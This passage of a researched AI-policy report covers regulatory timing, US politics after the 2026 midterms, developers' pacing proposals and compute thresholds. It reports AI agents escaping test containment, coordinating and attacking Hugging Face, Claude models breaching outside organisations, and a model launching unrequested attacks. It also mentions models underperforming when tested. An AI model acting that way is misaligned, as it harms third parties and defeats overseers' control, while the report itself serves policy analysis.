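The AI Act also shows the danger of acting too soon. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations, and they became a central dispute after ChatGPT's release. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have largely missed general-purpose models, which became some of the decade's most important AI products.

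Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says Anthropic favoured restraint in 2023 and 2024 because, although it expected AI to create biological and loss-of-control risks, it did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It feared that detailed laws would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview revealed about cybersecurity. Anthropic, which would be subject to those rules, has released its own proposal for them.

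Amodei still wants to leave the strictest measures until later. He suggests designing policy for the dangers emerging now and laying foundations for a faster response to new ones. But he also warns that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to act. If he is right, rules designed for today's dangers will be out of date by the time they take effect, unless the foundations include legal powers that officials can use quickly.

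Regulation can also delay useful technology. Amodei points out that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American and European approval systems, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and that many have serious safety problems. AI may help produce much better drugs, but the slow procedures will remain until someone changes them. Rules for AI could go out of date in the same way.

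Acting early also risks responding to a false alarm. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others, and added to fears about AI and cyberattacks. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that officials investigated and concluded that neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state caused them. If the officials were right, an emergency AI law passed that week would have addressed the wrong problem. Giella also reports that Bill Gates objected to the debate about "kill switches", mechanisms for shutting down an AI system. Gates said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring.

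Whether legislators should act early depends partly on how easily they can repeal a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 10 per cent chance that a certain danger is real, and will know in two years. If it is real, having a rule during those two years prevents $50 billion of damage, so acting now has an expected benefit of $5 billion. The rule costs $1 billion a year. If they can repeal it as soon as the danger proves false, acting now costs $2 billion and is clearly worthwhile. But if an unnecessary rule would survive for another ten years, the 90 per cent chance of wasting a further $10 billion raises the expected cost to $11 billion, and waiting is better.

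### Rules designed to change

Several legal and voluntary devices try to make early action less of a gamble.

In an if-then commitment, a developer states in advance what it will do if its models reach a certain ability. The developer sets a capability threshold, chooses a test for it, and states which safeguards it will then need and what it will stop doing if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on the response. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away should expect the promise to require little beyond the testing.

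These commitments work only if the test detects the ability in time. A model that can distinguish the test from ordinary use may perform below its real ability. The trigger also has to leave time to prepare. If new safeguards take a year to build and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the developer must set the trigger at about one eighth of the dangerous level. A developer can also drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause. A law could make the commitment binding, but its definition of the trigger would have to hold up in court.

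A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Opponents no longer need a majority for repeal, which makes an early rule less risky to try. But renewal can become routine. Congress attached an expiry date to 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. A useful rule may also lapse in a quiet year when only the regulated companies are paying attention. And a sunset clause doesn't keep a law current before it expires, which matters because five years would span 15 doublings at the faster pace.

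A review date requires officials to reassess a law on schedule, but the law stays in force whatever they find. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need amending. A review may lead to a stricter law, a weaker one, or no change. With the Digital Omnibus, European legislators were able to amend the Act fairly quickly when the aim was to delay it.

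Delegated rule-making may suit a fast-moving technology best. The legislature sets the goal and the limits of an agency's authority, and the agency writes and updates the technical details. For example, the agency could keep a threshold based on computing power up to date. This approach requires a competent agency, though, and officials could loosen a rule as well as tighten it without a new vote. In the United States, Congress would also have to state the powers it wants an AI regulator to have, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

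These devices address different problems, and a law could combine them. It might let an agency update the tests, require a public review every year and expire after four years. None of them helps much if nobody can agree on the initial law.

### The political opening of late 2026

Americans want more caution on AI than their government has shown. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Respondents were divided on which party they trusted more on AI, with 23 per cent choosing the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

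Other polls are consistent with this. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to companies. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI and 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally.

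Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. CBS News (2026) projected the last undecided Senate race two weeks later, putting them at 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate of about 255 of the 435 House seats. The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the new majority plans many bills on AI systems and data centres from January 2027.

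It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites NBC News figures of 65 per cent for Democrats and 39 per cent for Republicans. The question combined the two subjects, so we cannot tell fear of dangerous models from anger about electricity bills in the answers. That anger was certainly strong. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that well-funded political groups favouring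 faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

President Trump remains the main obstacle to new law. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, and he has since said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it needs the votes shown here:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
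| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | about 35 |

Winning over four Republican senators is realistic, since several already support AI safety bills, but finding eleven is much harder. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. That majority exceeded two thirds, but the vote was procedural and the subject was energy. In September the Senate blocked a safety bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in an emergency shutdown. Democrats are also divided. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies like the ones banks need.

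Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He thinks the threat could force Congress to settle for light rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The veto makes hasty restrictions less likely, but it also blocks well-designed ones.

Congress can still do a good deal without the president's approval. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker expects committee chairs to use hearings, subpoenas and document requests early. These would help directly with the evidence dilemma, because companies hold much of the missing evidence. Congress can also attach AI provisions to spending and defence bills, which are politically difficult for a president to veto.

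### Drafting before the next incident

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that such workarounds will be enough. He thinks a law strong enough to slow the AI race won't pass until there is another "warning shot", an incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Political willingness to act could then grow ten- or a hundredfold within days. He therefore wants some people to write excellent legislation now, while they have time to think.

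Wiblin expects the debate after such an incident to be less technical. Many legislators would be new to the subject, and the public might welcome rules that punish AI companies, whether or not the rules improve safety. He thinks campaigners would rally around a simple demand such as "ban superintelligence". Someone would then have to turn the slogan into definitions, powers and exceptions, and a careful draft could keep an angry legislature from passing a useless or harmful law.

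Events since July support only part of this argument. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran worked on the AI Kill Switch Act. Giella reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. Congress had not passed it by late November, so a shocking incident and a ready bill were not enough to produce a law, at least while the president opposed binding rules.

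No one can choose the incident that prompts an emergency bill. It may resemble none of the cases the drafters had in mind, or be so severe that the law comes too late. It could also be a false alarm, which is a good reason to include a sunset clause in any such bill. Even an excellent draft saves only the weeks or months it would take to write one. Recruiting the inspectors and engineers to enforce the law takes much longer, so Wiblin's proposal to fund CAISSI through a bill the president can't easily veto may be more useful than another draft.

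## Why does the way advanced AI is rolled out matter so much?

Until such laws exist, each developer mostly decides for itself when to start using a new model, who gets it next and whether to publish its weights. The order of these steps affects how much harm a flaw can do and whether anyone can reverse it. A company can shut down a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

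### The deployment problem

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, described a dilemma for AI developers that he called the "deployment problem". A company that is about to build an extremely powerful AI system may cause a global catastrophe if it builds and uses the system as fast as it can, but if it moves slowly, someone less careful may build one first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the racers.

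He assumes that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive fairly soon, that such systems might develop dangerous goals of their own, and that people would struggle to tell whether they had. A product can therefore seem safe enough to sell long before it can be trusted with real power.

Karnofsky hopes that careful companies and governments will together stay strong enough to contain careless ones. He suggests six kinds of action, most of which depend on other people's cooperation:

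| Action | What a careful developer would do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Build systems with limited aims, have AI systems check one another, and study how they work inside | Rivals adopt the methods even if they cost time |
| Threat assessment | Measure and demonstrate how dangerous its systems are | Rivals and governments believe the evidence and act on it |
| Avoiding races | Share safety information, make agreements or merge | At least one willing rival, and competition law that allows it |
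| Selective sharing | Publish safety methods but protect weights and other sensitive details | Other developers keep their own secrets safe from hackers |
| Global monitoring | Help to find and stop dangerous projects | Governments have good tests, legal powers and a way to see large projects |
| Defensive deployment | Release safe systems promptly, for example to repair security flaws | Defenders use them before attackers have something similar |

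A developer can also misjudge its own position. In principle it should deploy a system once waiting is riskier than deploying, but Karnofsky warns that companies will easily convince themselves that their own systems are the safer ones. In an invented example, two companies are level, and whichever deploys first can hold back the other. Each believes that its own model carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's 10 per cent, and that another year of work would halve its own risk to 1 per cent. Each also expects an even chance that the rival will deploy first if it waits, so it puts the overall risk of waiting at 5.5 per cent, the average of 10 and 1. Deploying now, at 2 per cent, therefore looks responsible to both companies. But if each model really carries a 6 per cent risk, deploying now exposes the world to that risk, when an agreement to wait a year would have halved it.

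### Internal deployment

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In an August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

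METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, so the attack is poor evidence that they had any lasting hostile aim. It is much better evidence of weak oversight, because the test environment did not contain the agents, they coordinated for days, and the victim went public before the developer knew whose agents they were.

Similarly, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

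A contained test can reveal such behaviour without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra.

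During testing, a developer can still switch agents off and cancel their access, but it can only stop what it notices, and it cannot reverse an intrusion into someone else's computers. A rule could therefore treat testing as a form of use. The developer would have to show before the test that it can contain the model, have someone outside the project watch the agents, and notify affected organisations within days. Amodei's legislative outline would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally.

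In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he came to believe that AI companies should slow down because AI had advanced so fast since the summer, as companies used it to help build its successors, and because of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within 6 to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from the head of a company that sells AI agents, and the Hugging Face attack fell far short of what he describes.

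### Building the next model

A developer can use its newest model to write code, choose training data and grade answers for the next model. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do all of this work, generation after generation, without human involvement. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that this might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems, because the methods for securing, monitoring and shaping them would matter much more.

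A flaw in one AI model can spread to its successors. Suppose a model grades its successor's answers during training and gives high grades to those that merely look careful. The successor learns from those grades and then grades the next model the same way. If new models come quickly, people have less time to examine each one and rely more on AI tools that may share the flaw. The company can return to an older model and retrain, but it first has to work out which model introduced the flaw.

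Outsiders know little about how much of their development cycle AI companies have automated. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a proposal from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, that companies report this to the government. Such reports would cost little compared with training a model, and officials would need them to know whether a speed limit was necessary or working.

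### Selected users and the general public

Restricted release can give people who defend computer systems a head start over attackers. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that the company held Mythos back from February to June, and that Amodei later said it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

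When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September it had classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and it began the rollout two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

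Even when a company restricts a model's release, an approved user can misuse it, and a thief can steal that user's access. The company can close the account, but anyone who has already used the model to find a security flaw can still exploit it. Restricted release also lets a private company decide who is protected first. A large bank is an easier partner than a small hospital, although the hospital may need more help. A rule could require developers to publish how they choose users, reserve places for hospitals and utilities, and keep records of use that an inspector can read.

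In 2023, OpenAI made the case for wider release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. If the public uses a series of steadily stronger models, people can adapt and governments can write rules while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Millions of users also find faults that a few hundred testers miss, but some of those users will look for ways around the safeguards.

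A developer that keeps a model's weights private can at least partly reverse a general release. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* mentions a period in 2026 when Anthropic rolled back its Fable model. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase what people have already made with it, and it disrupts businesses that depend on the model. Regulators could ask a developer to prove that its filters withstand determined attacks, and to keep an older version ready so that withdrawing the new one is practical.

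### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only step in the rollout that nobody can reverse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, at minimal cost and effort. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a new task, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

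Open models also help research and users with few resources, and many people build on them. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the coding platform GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. They admit there is little direct evidence of what open-weight advanced models add to the economy.

Some researchers propose tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes a model only after credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable. Because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, the evidence should come from tests of the model without them. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, to find problems while it can still fix them.

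One careful company can't enforce such a system. Özcan and colleagues point out that a second company can freely publish a model that the first considers too dangerous to release openly. They cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The estimate is now old, but if an equally capable open model appears within a year, restricted release gives hospitals and banks less than a year to repair the flaws that Mythos or Astra can find.

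### Waiting before the next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company may use the model for safety and security research during those two weeks, once it has checked that internal use is safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model before it helps build anything else.

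Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days at first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rule would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, with an exception for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Companies could keep using older models as assistants during the wait.

That last point limits how much time the rule would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. If the length of task that AI can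 complete doubles every four months, a 60-day-old AI model can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long as the newest one can, and a 14-day-old one about 92 per cent.

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. In the AI Futures model, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. But the ratio was higher for a 14-day wait, at 2.6, so it may keep falling as waits get longer. If it does, six months would be too short. These delay estimates all come from one forecasting model, and a different model could give very different answers.

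Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

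Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides which research counts as safety work. Its stock-market prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the delay is more likely to have been real but less likely to have been a new concession. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, agrees with much of Amodei's proposal but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. Common Dreams quotes him predicting that the company will continue to oppose strong safety laws.

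In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such rough first attempts. Fully tested safety practices could take decades to develop, so he thinks companies should try imperfect ones early and keep revising them, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics judge a policy less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether it eventually settles the open questions. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, so this is a reasonable standard for the 14-day wait. But outsiders can apply it only if Anthropic publishes when each wait began, what staff did with the model during it and what they learned.

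Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, explaining that public release is dangerous but less so than recursive self-improvement. If a developer can't make a model safe enough for customers, it certainly shouldn't let the model design the next one.

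Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule, because reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more to a company than selling today's models. He cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of 2026. Brinton makes a similar proposal and uses METR's data to measure the gap. From late February to late September, the models available to most Anthropic staff averaged about 5 points higher on the company's combined benchmark index than those available to the public.

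Patel's condition conflicts with restricted release. Under his rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to develop its successor while withholding it from the public to protect other people's computers. Anthropic would have had to stop using its best model for research or release it sooner, and a company in a race might choose the earlier release. Three months of public use without incident would also be weak evidence that a model is safe for AI research, because customers rarely give a model the chance to sabotage the training of another one. AdamYedidia, who otherwise supports the idea, doubts this part of Patel's argument.

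### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The company argues that people might be unable to control a system they could not understand, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing.

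The company suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities a model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it takes little compute to calculate and improves fairly smoothly as models grow. OpenAI has published its progress on perplexity and calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

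The essay gives no number for any limit or threshold. OpenAI does not explain how much monitorability is enough, who would judge it, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. It also does not say whether a developer must stop training at a threshold or only hold back release. That difference is crucial because the July attack came from models under test. OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but does not propose a way to make that decision.

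Perplexity is also an imperfect measure. A model's perplexity depends on the test text, so rival developers would have to agree on a common, secret set. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI's published figures are for base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they do once developers have trained them to act as agents and given them tools. Perplexity also doesn't provide the direct comparison with a person that OpenAI's first principle requires.

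OpenAI was more specific about institutions three years earlier. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability could grow, and an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. The new proposal names no such authority. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control and thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

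Amodei's outline has a similar gap. He would let officials block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he leaves an agency such as CAISSI to set the thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic now agree in public that progress should sometimes depend on safeguards, but neither has said at what point progress would have to stop.

### The case for a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and halt work on advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders compared the situation to a car speeding towards a cliff, saying the driver should brake rather than just slow down. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still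 Can*, similarly urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone can judge dangerous models case by case. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model may do in future. They fear that an approval system would let companies carry on as dangerously as before, but with official endorsement. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Mowshowitz says that every plan he knows for life after superintelligence ends with AI in charge or something at least as bad, so the sensible course is not to build superintelligence.

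A ban avoids arguments about whether a particular safeguard is good enough, but it still needs a threshold officials can measure. Models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks and fail at others most adults find easy, so the first model that "surpasses human intellectual capabilities" could arrive next year or not for decades, depending on the test. Developers also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. An enforceable ban would have to stop them some distance short of superintelligence, using a proxy such as computing power or benchmark scores. It would face much the same measurement problem as OpenAI's limits.

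The temporary pause in the bill is easier to apply, because officials could order companies to stop large training runs without defining superintelligence. But President Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. Even if it became law, it would bind only developers the United States can regulate. A ban among several countries would need verification.

### The case against any slowdown

Slowing AI down could also cause deaths, by delaying cures. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a slowdown postpones this by a year, about 6 million more people would die, or 0.075 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. Judged only by those people's survival, the delay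 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For a delay of 126 days, the break-even point is about 0.026 points. The one-tenth figure is invented, and nobody can measure the deaths caused by delay or the reduction in risk. But someone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks extra time would help should accept a slowdown of this length, unlike someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

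Pacing the frontier may do less harm than this, because existing models stay on the market. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November even though it had postponed its next training run. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals take years to adopt new tools, progress in medicine depends more on adoption than on whether the next model arrives in March or July.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem for a national slowdown. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine a slower pace at home with limits on chip exports to China, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from copying models through their outputs. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies and that there are ways to manage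 the danger of China catching up. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would not, competition with China is not his main reason for opposing a pause.

Open models also weaken a slowdown. If a developer waits 90 days but an equally capable open model is already available, anyone can use that one instead, including people who want to misuse it. This is a strong objection to relying on restricted release alone, but a weaker one to limits on recursive self-improvement. Building a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which people don't get by downloading the weights. Slowing the leaders may also slow the open developers who copy them, since those developers can't train their models on the answers of a model they can't use.

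## Which rules would developers have to follow?

Apart from limits on pace, governments have passed or proposed many laws with more ordinary requirements for AI developers, such as publishing safety plans, securing model weights and reporting accidents. Each law must define which developers and models it covers. Too narrow a definition exempts a dangerous model from every requirement, and too broad a definition makes a university laboratory do the same paperwork as Google.

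### Which models and companies the rules cover

Most of the rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 1 trillion weights and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. California chose that figure for SB 53, a state law on frontier models that has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act also uses it and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). So does the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July.

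The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The framework that Amodei's company, Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 uses the same figure but leaves out smaller companies.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
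| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | In force | Over 10²⁵, or the Commission designates the model | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Over 10²⁶ | Three tiers |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

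Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the company's chips and electricity use. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and would have no obligations under Californian law. Distillation makes the problem worse because it also produces capable models with little compute.

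The thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If 1,000 copies each wrote 50 tokens a second for eight days, they would use about 1.4 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the training total. A thousand agents working together can do things that a single copy can't, but their work doesn't count towards the threshold. Under both SB 53 and the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026), the total does include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work into post-training.

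Revenue thresholds spare small firms, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls this the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without being subject to those duties. The name seems to refer to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that superintelligence would be its first product.

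The July bill partly fixed this. Any developer above the compute threshold must now meet basic transparency and incident-reporting duties. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier, which would contain about five companies, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and its members must also retain a licensed outside verifier. As the commentary describes the tiers, a laboratory with no revenue would apparently still avoid the audit, however much it spent. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem because it covers developers that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold.

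A capability trigger would target dangerous abilities directly. Crowell & Moring report that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence partly by whether a model can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some current models can already do the first two to some degree, so which models the definition covers depends largely on how many of the criteria a model must meet and how strongly. Officials also can't measure an ability before the model exists.

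Finally, a law can let officials name particular companies or models. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users. This can bring an unusually capable small model under the rules, but only after someone has noticed it. The developer can contest the decision.

### Safety plans, risk assessments and tests

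California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, the state can penalize a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law allows such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

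The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to do this and calls for a safety framework and a report on each model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duties in the Act itself apply to every developer that sells in the EU, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

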